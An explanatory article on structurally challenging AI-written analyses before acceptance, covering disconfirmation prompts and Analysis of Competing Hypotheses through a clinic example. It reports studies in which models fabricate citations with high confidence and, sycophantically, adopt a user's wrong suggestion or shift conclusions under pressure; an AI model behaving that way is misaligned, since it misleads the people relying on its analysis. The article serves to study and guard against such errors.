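# Structured challenge of AI-generated analysis before it is accepted

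## What a structured challenge is and what it looks for

A structured challenge is a fixed set of questions or steps that a team uses to find faults in a draft or finished analysis before anyone relies on it. Intelligence agencies developed most of the methods for human analysts. These methods include the key assumptions check (listing what must be true for a conclusion to hold, and testing each item) and devil's advocacy (assigning someone to argue the strongest case against a conclusion). Teams now apply the same methods to assessments, reports and recommendations written by language models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

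Suppose the manager of a medical clinic asks a language model why fewer patients are missing their appointments. The model produces a one-page brief concluding that missed appointments fell from 12% to 8% because text reminders began in March. The manager now has to decide whether to pay for another year of reminders.

Two other explanations fit the same figures. The clinic may have changed how it records missed appointments, or it may have removed patients who often missed them. Suppose the clinic books 1,000 appointments a month and patients miss 120. If 40 of those were same-day cancellations and the receptionists stopped counting them as missed, the rate drops to 80 in 1,000, or 8%, although no patient has changed their behaviour. Or suppose the clinic removed a group of patients who booked 60 appointments a month and missed 45 of them. That leaves 75 missed out of 940, which also rounds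 to 8%.

A structured challenge to this brief has four parts. The first is a specific claim to test, such as "the reminders caused the fall". The whole brief is too loose a target because it contains dates, percentages and a statement about causes. The second is a question, such as "What would we expect to see if this were false?" or "What else would produce the same numbers?", written in advance so that a reviewer in a hurry can't skip an awkward one. The third is someone or something to ask the question, which could be a colleague, the model that wrote the brief or a different model. The fourth is a rule for what happens to the analysis afterwards. For example, if a rival explanation survives the questioning, the clinic might take the word "because" out of the brief until somebody has checked the recording rules. Without such a rule, the manager can sign the brief even after a reviewer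 raises a fatal objection.

The routine takes place after drafting and before the acceptance decision, in which a named person decides whether to use, revise or reject the analysis. If the manager asks the same questions after paying for the reminders, the answers may help next year but come too late for this decision.

Testing a model before deployment is different from challenging a particular analysis. In *Before the Action* (2026), Zhong, Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models 988 cases with inconclusive evidence and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Another model then compared the answers in pairs to produce a ranking. Such a ranking can help the clinic choose a model, but the manager can't use it to determine whether this brief is right about reminders. Analyses from a high-scoring model still need to be challenged. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), a test of 14 leading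 models, those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most under pressure towards a particular answer.

"Red-teaming" causes some confusion because people who work on AI safety mostly use it to mean trying to get a model past its safeguards, for instance to make it give dangerous instructions. The military sense is closer to a structured challenge. The US Army's *Red Team Handbook*, from its University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), describes trained people using structured tools to question assumptions, find information that planners missed and develop alternatives. They examine a plan, and a structured challenge likewise examines the model's output, because a model with flawless safeguards could still have written the clinic's brief.

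Fact-checking is the closest practice to a structured challenge, which often includes some of it. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a model extracts every concrete claim from an AI-written paper and labels it as supported by the original paper, contradictory to it, or neutral, meaning absent from the original but reasonable. A second model then re-examines the supposed contradictions to remove false alarms. A similar check of the clinic's brief against its records would label the 12%, the 8% and the March start date as supported. The causal claim, which is the only one the manager's decision depends on, would probably be labelled neutral, because it is reasonable and the records contain nothing about causes.

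### Seven kinds of error

The faults that a challenge looks for fall into seven classes. The examples are mistakes that a brief like the clinic's could contain.

| Error | Example | What a reviewer needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or misattributed source | A citation to a national study of text reminders that nobody ever published | The sources |
| Factual error | A patient list of 9,400, where the register has 4,900 | The sources |
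| Internal contradiction | A fall to 8% in the summary and to 9% in the table below it | The text alone |
| Inference that does not follow | "The rate fell after March, so the reminders caused the fall" | The text alone, in most cases |
| Hidden assumption or neglected alternative | An unstated premise that staff counted missed appointments the same way all year | The text to notice it, outside knowledge to settle it |
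| Omission | No figures for the same months of the previous year, although the records hold them | The sources, or outside knowledge where no source covers the point |
| Overconfidence | "Reminders will certainly keep the rate at 8%", on the strength of one before-and-after comparison | The text for the wording, later outcomes for the rest |

The classes overlap. The clinic's "because" is a weak inference that also rests on a hidden assumption and neglects two alternatives. Anyone counting errors has to decide beforehand whether to count that as one fault or three.

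Contradictions are the easiest to look for because both conflicting statements are in the text. The scoring rules in *TVIR* (2026), a project on AI agents that write illustrated research reports, give two typical cases. In one, the results make success unlikely, but the conclusion calls it almost certain. In the other, a finding comes with a warning against generalising and is later stated as a general truth. A careful reader can also notice when a report says that one event followed another and then treats the first as the cause of the second. A reader can even detect a few invented references without searching for them. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the labels that people attach to writing they take to be AI-generated, and one of them is "ISBNs have invalid checksums". The last digit of a book's ISBN is calculated from the digits before it, so a made-up number often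 fails the check.

Most bad references take more work than that to catch. A catalogue search exposes a study that does not exist, but someone has to open and read a real study to find out that it doesn't support the claim. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. All of them came from an automated tool's list of suspects, so real citations that subtly misstated their source would not have shown up.

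Reviewers can also detect factual errors and many omissions only by comparing the analysis with its source material. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), expert reviewers of AI-drafted regulatory documents found no critical regulatory errors, but they did find wrong values, such as a mix-up between 11 and 7 hours for the onset of an effect, as well as a link between dose and response where none existed, and missing control-group results. A document that leaves out its control group can read as smoothly as a complete one. Exact quotations can also mislead. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes through research agents (programs that search for documents and write them up), includes a category for passages that an agent copied word for word but took out of context.

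*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) distinguishes errors that contradict the source from errors that add material the source doesn't support. A reviewer can show a contradiction by pointing to the line it conflicts with, but has to read the whole source to establish that an addition is unsupported.

When the model has calculated something, "the sources" include its code. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on how people judge AI data analysis, used two kinds of planted mistake. In one, the code was right but the sentence misstated its result. In the other, the code left out a filtering step, so the number was wrong. The clinic's equivalent would be a script that fails to exclude appointments the clinic cancelled. Nobody could find that mistake by reading the brief or by comparing it with the script's output, since the two would agree.

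The remaining faults can't be found from the text and sources alone. If the receptionists changed their recording habits in March and nobody wrote it down, only they know about the change. A reviewer can still work out what to ask from the text, because comparing 12% with 8% obviously requires both figures to use the same definition. In his foreword to Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, describes the same pattern in forecasts by human experts that had plausible premises, valid logic and near-unanimous agreement but turned out completely wrong because one premise was false.

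A reader can notice overconfidence when "certainly" appears next to thin evidence, but a model's numerical confidence rating is much harder to judge from the page. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi and European data-protection law. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' stated confidence averaged 0.91 for citations they had fabricated and 0.95 for correct answers. No cut-off between those figures would remove the fabrications without also removing most of the correct answers.

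### Where the methods come from

Heuer (1927–2018) was a CIA operations officer who later worked on analytic methods. His book collects articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986, which draw on psychological research into how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. The chapter *Strategies for Analytical Judgment* (1999) argues that most analysts "satisfice", a term from the economist Herbert Simon. They pick the first explanation that looks good enough, sort the evidence by whether it supports that explanation, and accept it if the evidence fits reasonably well.

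Heuer sees three weaknesses in this. An analyst with one explanation in mind overlooks information that doesn't bear on it. The right explanation may never be among those considered. And the analyst gathers support without asking whether the same evidence would fit a rival explanation equally well. In Heuer's example, a fever shows a doctor that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. He calls this missing quality diagnosticity, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The clinic's drop from 12% to 8% also does little to identify its cause if the reminders, the new recording rule and the removals all date from the same month.

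Heuer's claim about analysts rests, by his own account, on personal experience and conversations. He had experimental evidence for the narrower point that people look for confirmation. The psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind it by proposing sequences of their own. The rule was any three ascending numbers. Most people tried sequences that fitted their first guess, and only six were right the first time they announced an answer. Heuer's remedy, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, compares each item of evidence with several explanations and rejects the explanations that fit the evidence worst.

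The CIA had meanwhile found that demanding better arguments was not enough. Robert Gates, who ran its analytic directorate from 1982 to 1986, read nearly all major drafts himself and sent many back. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who wrote the introduction to Heuer's book, says that Gates changed the standard of review from "looks good to me" to "show me your evidence". Analysts paid far more attention to the basis of their judgments, but they had no guidelines for meeting the new standard, and some of those involved complained of wasted effort. MacEachin, who held the same post from 1993 to 1996, tried to supply the guidelines by setting common standards.

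The agency later set out the techniques in a manual, *A Tradecraft Primer*, to help analysts deal with hard problems, poor information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". The manual was in circulation by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency published its own *A Tradecraft Primer* as a companion. The techniques were now called structured analytic techniques, where Davis's generation had said "alternative" or "challenge" analysis. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies strongly promoted the techniques but made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis.

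### From analysts to language models

People have applied the techniques to language models for two separate reasons. The first concerns the reader. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, Debora Pfaff (2026) warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that an analyst short of time may accept them uncritically. She wants devil's advocacy and structured techniques to keep human thinking at the centre. Her argument doesn't depend on how models work, because the clinic's manager can satisfice on a brief whether a person or a model wrote it.

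The other reason is an analogy between models and people. Models show biases like ours, so remedies for ours should work on them. An informal web page, *SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, makes the strongest version of this argument. It calls the two problems "structurally identical" and pairs each human bias with a model failure, matching confirmation bias, for example, with sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want). The idea is also appealing because the techniques are already lists of steps that someone can paste into a prompt. The same page acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how much the techniques reduce bias in models.

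The analogy has some support. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on multiple-choice scenarios for eight human biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, depending on the model. But confirmation bias, Heuer's main concern, was not the main problem in every model. Microsoft's phi-4 avoided the biased answer in 98.9% of the confirmation bias scenarios, but in only 48.6% of those for overattribution, the tendency to explain what people do by their character instead of their circumstances. The models tested are now old, and choosing an answer to a short question is very different from writing a brief.

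*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. This could mean that the biases have faded, or that the models' training data included these well-known puzzles and their answers. Even where models behave as people do, the causes may differ. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of such biases, uses the human terms only to describe behaviour, which it attributes to statistical patterns in training data rather than to mental shortcuts.

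Heuer's account also fits AI errors only partly. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates errors that copy human biases from errors that arise because models lack abilities people have. Heuer's account doesn't cover fabricated citations, since his satisficing analyst chooses badly among real reports.

So the analogy is a hypothesis, and each technique needs its own test on models. In one of the more direct tests so far, Zhong and colleagues gave models structured analytic techniques to use while generating hypotheses. The effects were mixed and varied by model. However, the study tested how models produce explanations, which is a different task from helping a reviewer find the fault in a finished brief.

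## Disconfirmation prompts: asking what would prove the analysis wrong

A disconfirmation prompt is an instruction to look for evidence or cases that would show a conclusion is false. The clinic's manager might ask "What would we expect to see if the reminders had not caused the fall?" Most people would instead ask "Is this brief right?", which encourages a search for support, and a false conclusion can collect a great deal of support. Wason's number task, which Heuer cited as evidence that people look for confirmation, shows how this happens.

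### How a wrong guess survives its tests

In Wason's task, participants proposed sequences, and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted the rule behind 2, 4, 6. They could announce a rule whenever they felt ready and continue if it was wrong. A session could last 45 minutes.

Suppose a participant guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12. The experimenter says yes, then says yes again to 20, 22, 24 and to 100, 102, 104. The guess is still wrong, because the real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Every sequence that fits the guess also fits the real rule, so the participant could keep testing such sequences for the full 45 minutes without hearing a no.

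Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. The guess predicts a no, but the experimenter would have said yes, and the participant would have had to think again. Testing a sequence that doesn't fit the guess doesn't always work, though. The sequence 6, 4, 2 doesn't fit either, but the experimenter would have said no, just as the guess predicts.

In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only six of the 29 participants were right the first time, but 21 eventually found the right answer. Those six ran an average of 1.79 tests that went against their own guess for every test that fitted it. The other 23 averaged 0.24, or roughly one for every four.

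In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that the value of this preference for agreeable tests, which psychologists traditionally considered irrational, depends on how the guess relates to the real rule. If the two rules are swapped, so that the participant guesses "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers that go up by two", the participant expects 1, 2, 3 to pass, and the experimenter's no refutes the guess. Sequences outside the guess, such as 3, 2, 1, can't refute it, because they all get the no that it predicts. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) covers all the possible relations between guess and rule. Only a test that the guesser expects to fail can refute a guess that is too narrow, and only a test that the guesser expects to pass can refute one that is too broad. When the guess and the rule partly overlap, either kind of test can refute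 the guess.

The clinic's claim may be too narrow in Wason's sense. If the receptionists changed what they count as missed, the rate fell for everybody, and "it fell for patients who got a reminder" is true but leaves out most of what happened. Checking more patients who got reminders will confirm the claim every time, so the manager has to check patients who got none. If the brief had instead claimed that reminders work at every age, the manager could refute that by looking at the over-80s, where the claim predicts a fall.

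### Language models on Wason's task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, for a total of eleven settings. Every game opened with a sequence that fitted four different rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". They used each of 20 opening sequences in four games, one for each possible hidden rule, which gave 80 test games.

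Each game ran for 45 rounds. In each round the model stated its current guess and then proposed a sequence, and a program replied yes or no to the sequence but gave no feedback on the guess. The researchers counted a game as solved if any guess matched the rule, even if the model later abandoned it. To calculate Wason's ratio, they had another model translate each guess into a short program and ran the proposed sequence through it. With plain instructions the ratio was below one in every setting, from 0.14 to 0.72, so all the models mostly proposed sequences that fitted their own guesses.

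The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. Under Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one feature of an example, constructs a sequence with the opposite feature and tests whether it still fits the rule. If the example is 12, −36, −36 and the feature is that the last two numbers are equal, the model might try 2, 4, 6. Dual-Goal relabels sequences that fit the rule as "DAX" and all others as "MED", and the model now has to find a description of each, so a sequence that breaks the rule is also an example of something it is trying to describe.

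The paper's summary gives an average rise in success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the average of the two prompts across the six settings with thinking. The same calculation across all eleven settings gives a rise from 32% to 39%.

| Setting | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With thinking** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% |
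| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Average | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| **Without thinking** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Average | 19% | 25% | 13% |

With thinking enabled, both prompts helped every model. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained the least, going from 58 solved games to 62, while Qwen3-32B went from 33 to 49. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised scores by about 6 points on average, and Dual-Goal lowered them by about 6.

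The answer format may explain much of this difference. The instructions allowed one line per turn, so models without thinking produced only 6 to 24 tokens (word fragments) a turn and had no room to work out the opposite of a feature. With thinking, they produced roughly 1,000 to 2,300. With plain instructions, GPT-4o solved nine of 80 games, and in all nine its first guess, made before any testing, was right. It never recovered from a wrong first guess in the other 71. A team that uses a disconfirmation prompt on a model without a thinking mode should at least let the model write out its reasoning.

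Settings with a higher ratio tended to solve more games, but the ratio can't be the whole explanation. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Dual-Goal also had uneven effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but lowered it from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even ones. Each of those figures is based on only 15 games, so some of the difference may be chance.

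Think-in-Opposites also helped with a second puzzle, in which the model has to discover which objects switch on a machine. It added 9 points on average with thinking and almost nothing without it. Training also taught Qwen3-8B the habit. After training on Qwen3-32B's responses to Think-in-Opposites, it went from 21% to 59% on the number task with no special prompt. Another version of Qwen3-8B, trained on its own responses, improved at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. Given up to five retries, it solved 60% of a set of competition problems, compared with 33% before the training.

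These models date from 2025 or earlier. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested 12 models, some of them newer, on a word version of the task. The model sees three items, such as "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has up to 20 turns to discover that the rule is "animals". They chose the items from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests fitted its own guess. Among the models without built-in reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests fitted the model's own guess, and the best of these models solved 41% of games.

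The researchers didn't try a disconfirmation prompt, so this is only a correlation among models that differ in many other ways. Their account of the failures is still useful. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter. After refuting a guess, a model still has to think of a better one, and a prompt that only asks for refutation may not help with that.

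### From a puzzle to a report

In Jhaveri and colleagues' number task, a program containing the rule answers every test immediately and correctly. In the mathematics experiment, too, the model was always told when its answer was wrong. A report's author often has no source for such answers. The clinic could find out whether the reminders work by not sending them to half its patients for a few months, but the manager has to decide now.

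Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, see the same gap in data analysis by AI agents. The evidence against a claim is often missing because nobody ran the experiment that would have refuted it, or nobody published the result. They want agents to spend their effort mainly on finding ways a claim could fail, but their position paper doesn't test the idea. A model can describe the missing experiment, but any result it gives would be another fabrication.

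Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested something closer to real analysis, with much newer models. Their agents had to find evidence by searching small collections of invented documents. For example, a user asks who wrote a set of tables and adds that they believe it was Maren Corvane but aren't sure. Some documents support this wrong answer and others support the right one. The agent can search or open a document up to eight times in total before it has to answer.

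The user's wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 42. Both models found the opposing documents far less often than when the user suggested nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened them about as often as it did without a suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

Xiao and Yu then added a disconfirmation prompt, which instructed the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. Qwen3-Next opened opposing documents more often, and its accuracy rose 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points, more than it had fallen because of the suggestion, although the model opened those documents about as often as before. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy,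 which the suggestion had not reduced, did not change. A second instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate answer, had almost no effect on Qwen3-Next.

Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, but the MiniMax result suggests that a team should not judge a challenge by how much contrary evidence the model looks at. It also suggests that the team should try its prompt on a few analyses with known faults, using the model it plans to rely on.

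### Forecasts and anchors

A forecaster can consider reasons why an event might not happen but can't look up the outcome in advance. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. Each forecast's score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast for an event that then occurs scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and the models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

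Several of the prompts were versions of "consider the opposite", which means looking for reasons one's own answer might be wrong. Compared with just asking for a forecast, listing pros and cons improved the score by 0.009, imagining scenarios in which the event does and doesn't occur improved it by 0.007, and counterfactual reasoning improved it by 0.004. A prompt against anchoring (the pull of a first number or suggestion on later judgments) worsened it by 0.001. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tried.

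Two prompts clearly made forecasts less accurate. "Propose-Evaluate-Select", which the researchers class with the prompts that weigh opposing views, worsened the score by 0.033. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning, or updating a probability as evidence comes in, worsened it by 0.030. The Bayesian prompt also moved forecasts to an average of 20 points from 50%, instead of 13, making them more confident but less accurate. A second round of tests added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and combined several prompts into longer ones. Again, no prompt reliably improved accuracy, and one elaborate prompt written by expert forecasters reduced it.

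The most promising prompts asked how often similar events had happened in the past. They gave small improvements in a simpler analysis, though not in the main one. They may have helped because a past frequency can add a fact the model had left out, whereas a list of pros and cons can rearrange information it had already used.

Studies of anchoring are no more encouraging. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o "expert" opinions and tested four remedies, including step-by-step reasoning, reflection and an instruction to ignore the opinion. None worked well. Reflection is close to "consider the opposite", though not quite the same. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also found no remedy that removed the effect, although reasoning reduced it most. Both studies recommend supplying more varied information, so that no single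 item dominates.

Xiao and Yu's results on newer models suggest the same thing. When they moved a document supporting the wrong answer to the top of the search results, agents adopted that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points in the nine models with a clear effect. When they put all the relevant evidence in the prompt, placing the same document first made no detectable difference in nine of the ten models. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, it gives the clinic's manager a reason to paste in the booking records instead of leaving the model to search for them.

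### A prompt for the clinic's brief

None of these studies tested a disconfirmation prompt on a finished report, so any advice about wording one is partly inference. The easiest mistake is to ask "What could be wrong with this analysis?" That question can produce only general caveats, such as that correlation isn't causation, that other factors may have contributed, and that the data may be incomplete. These caveats apply to almost any before-and-after comparison, so the manager learns nothing about this one.

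A more useful prompt makes the model name an observation that would refute the claim, say where someone would have recorded it, and then go and look. For example:

> According to the brief, text reminders caused missed appointments to fall from 12% to 8%. Name up to three things we would expect to see if this were false but not if it were true. For each one, name the record that would show it and the figure that would count against the claim. Then check the record and quote the entry. If you don't have the record, write "not checked" and say who could check it. Leave out general limitations.

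Suppose the model proposes looking at patients with no mobile number on file, since they can't have received a text reminder. They book 200 of the clinic's 1,000 monthly appointments and used to miss 24 (12%). If the reminders caused the whole fall in missed appointments, these patients should still miss about 24. The other patients would then miss the remaining 56 of the 80 appointments now missed each month, which is 7% of their 800. If a new recording rule caused the fall, both groups should drop to about 8%, and the patients with no mobile number should miss about 16.

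The figure to look for is 24 or 16. Looking only at the patients who got texts would help much less, because 7% and 8% are hard to tell apart. One month of data won't be enough, since a count that averages 24 will often be 5 higher or lower by chance. Over six months the two explanations predict about 144 and 96, which is a much clearer difference.

The prompt asks for the figure before the check because a model or manager who sees the actual number first can usually reconcile it with the claim. It asks for the entry itself so that a person can compare it with the record. The manager should make both that comparison and the final judgment about the claim, because Haiku and MiniMax both opened the right documents and still gave wrong answers.

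If the patients without mobiles still miss 24 appointments a month, the claim has passed a test it could have failed, but something else may have changed in March that affected only patients with phones, such as a new booking app. If the clinic doesn't record which patients have mobile numbers, the manager should record the test as "not checked" and will have to ask the receptionists whether they changed what they count.

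## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses applied to a model's conclusion

A disconfirmation prompt tests one claim. If patients without a mobile phone also stopped missing appointments, the clinic's manager learns that the reminders probably weren't the cause, but doesn't learn what the cause was. Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) tests rival explanations side by side, so a team that applies it to a model's conclusion treats that conclusion as one of several explanations.

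### The eight steps

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, had analysts work through ACH in eight steps. For the clinic's brief, the steps would look like this:

1. List the possible explanations. Here they are the reminders, a change in how receptionists record missed appointments, and the removal of patients who often missed them.
2. List the evidence that bears on the question, such as the monthly rates and the figures for patients without a mobile.
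3. Draw a table (the "matrix") with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row and rate how well the item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Take out the rows that don't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The explanation with the least against it is provisionally the most likely.
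6. Check whether the result depends on one or two items that someone could read differently.
7. Report the conclusion, including how the rival explanations fared.
8. Name future observations that would change the judgment. For example, if the receptionists return to an old recording rule and the rate goes back to 12% while the texts continue, the reminders did little.

For the first step, Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends using a group of analysts with different perspectives, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. His closing checklist, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, explains that the sixth step matters because a conclusion may come from the assumptions an analyst used to interpret the evidence rather than from the evidence itself.

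The fifth step disregards all the evidence in an explanation's favour because, as with disconfirmation prompts, a false explanation can have plenty of support. One fact that would be surprising if the reminders had worked is more useful than ten that fit that explanation and a new recording rule equally well.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But "the reminders caused the fall" is a claim about one clinic in one year, and hardly any single fact could refute it outright. The manager therefore needs to know how much more or less probable the evidence makes it.

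### How much one fact can tell

The British defence ministry's handbook, which Mandel and colleagues quote, tells analysts to ask of each explanation: "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would the evidence be?" The answer is a probability. Dividing the answer for one explanation by the answer for another gives the diagnosticity of the evidence between the two:

diagnosticity = P(evidence if A is true) ÷ P(evidence if B is true)

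By Bayes' theorem, the odds of A against B after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. A ratio of 8 turns even odds into 8 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

If all three changes date from March, the ratio for the fall that month is about 1 for every pair of explanations, so the brief's main evidence does not help distinguish between them.

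Now suppose the manager checks the patients without a mobile and finds that their rate fell just as much as everyone else's. If the reminders were responsible, this would be surprising but not impossible, since some of these patients may have a relative who gets the texts, so say the probability is 0.1. A new recording rule would affect all patients alike, so say 0.8. Removing patients would lower both groups' rates equally only if the removed patients were spread evenly between the groups, so say 0.6. These numbers are assumptions, and someone who knows the clinic might change them.

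If the three explanations start out equally likely, each one's new probability is its share of the total, 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.5. The new probabilities are about 7% for the reminders (0.1 ÷ 1.5), 53% for changed recording and 40% for removed patients.

The ratio between changed recording and the reminders is 8, but between changed recording and removed patients it is only about 1.3. The manager can therefore remove the reminders from the brief's causal claim but can't yet replace them with either of the other two explanations. To distinguish between those two, the manager needs another fact, such as whether the number of registered patients dropped in March.

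The result also depends on the starting odds. If the manager had good reason to expect reminders to work and began at 60% for them and 20% for each of the other two explanations, the same evidence would leave reminders at about 18%, changed recording at 47% and removed patients at 35%. ACH has no step for starting odds, which Mandel and colleagues count among its faults.

The sixth step is to check what happens if an input changes. If many patients without a mobile turn out to have a relative who gets the texts, the manager might raise the 0.1 to 0.4. From equal starting odds, the probability would then be 22% for the reminders explanation and 44% for changed recording. It would be worth asking a few of these patients before rejecting the brief.

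### What the tally loses

Standard ACH uses ratings instead of probabilities. The table compares the two methods on the clinic's evidence.

| | Reminders | Changed recording | Removed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: the rate fell in March | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Rating: it fell as much among patients without a mobile | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| **Inconsistency tally** | **−2** | **0** | **0** |
| Assumed probability of the fall among patients without a mobile | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
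| **Result from equal starting odds** | **7%** | **53%** | **40%** |

The tally correctly puts the reminders last, but it ties the other two because it ignores the +2 and +1 ratings that distinguish them. It also gives the same −2 to a fact with a probability of 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.001, although the second would be far more damaging.

Ignoring supporting evidence can put an explanation with almost none ahead of one with much more. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher because only the negative ratings count, and −1 is better than −2.

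The tally also depends on how readily a reviewer uses the harshest rating, so two reviewers who agree entirely about the evidence can still rank the explanations differently. Suppose five facts count mildly against explanation A, for a total of −5, and three facts count more strongly against B. A reviewer who rates each of those three facts −2 puts B at −6, behind A. A reviewer who saves −2 for extreme cases rates each of the three facts −1, which puts B at −3, ahead of A.

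It is easier to count one fact twice when using a language model, because the model can phrase the same fact in several ways. Suppose the receptionists say they changed nothing, so the changed-recording hypothesis gets a −2, which ties it with the reminders hypothesis. The model then adds a row noting that the rate also fell among patients who book by landline. These are largely the patients without a mobile, so the row adds almost no new information, but it gives the reminders hypothesis another −2 and breaks the tie.

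Probabilities don't prevent this mistake by themselves. If the manager uses 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6 again for the landline row and multiplies, the probability of the reminders explanation drops from 7% to 1%. The manager should instead ask how likely the landline figure would be for someone who already knew about the patients without a mobile. It would be likely under all three explanations, so the ratio is about 1 and the probability stays at 7%.

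### Tests on human analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly assigned half to take ACH training and then use the method on a problem. The other half used whatever approach they liked and received the training afterwards.

The problem concerned a person from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts saw how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. For instance, 90% of one tribe but 10% of another were under 40. They also saw which characteristics the person had, and estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. The correct answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

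| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per estimate, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Average correlation between rated and calculated usefulness of the characteristics | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points. The differences between the groups in the first three rows could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that ACH does harm. But it gives no sign that ACH makes people more accurate, even at ranking the explanations, which is the method's main purpose.

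The last row shows a large and clear difference in favour of ACH. The analysts who used it were much better at recognising which characteristics helped to identify the tribe. This skill did not make their estimates more accurate, whereas in the other group the analysts who judged usefulness better also gave better estimates. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that working along the rows makes analysts think about the value of each item, but leaves them with only the crude tally for combining the items into a judgment.

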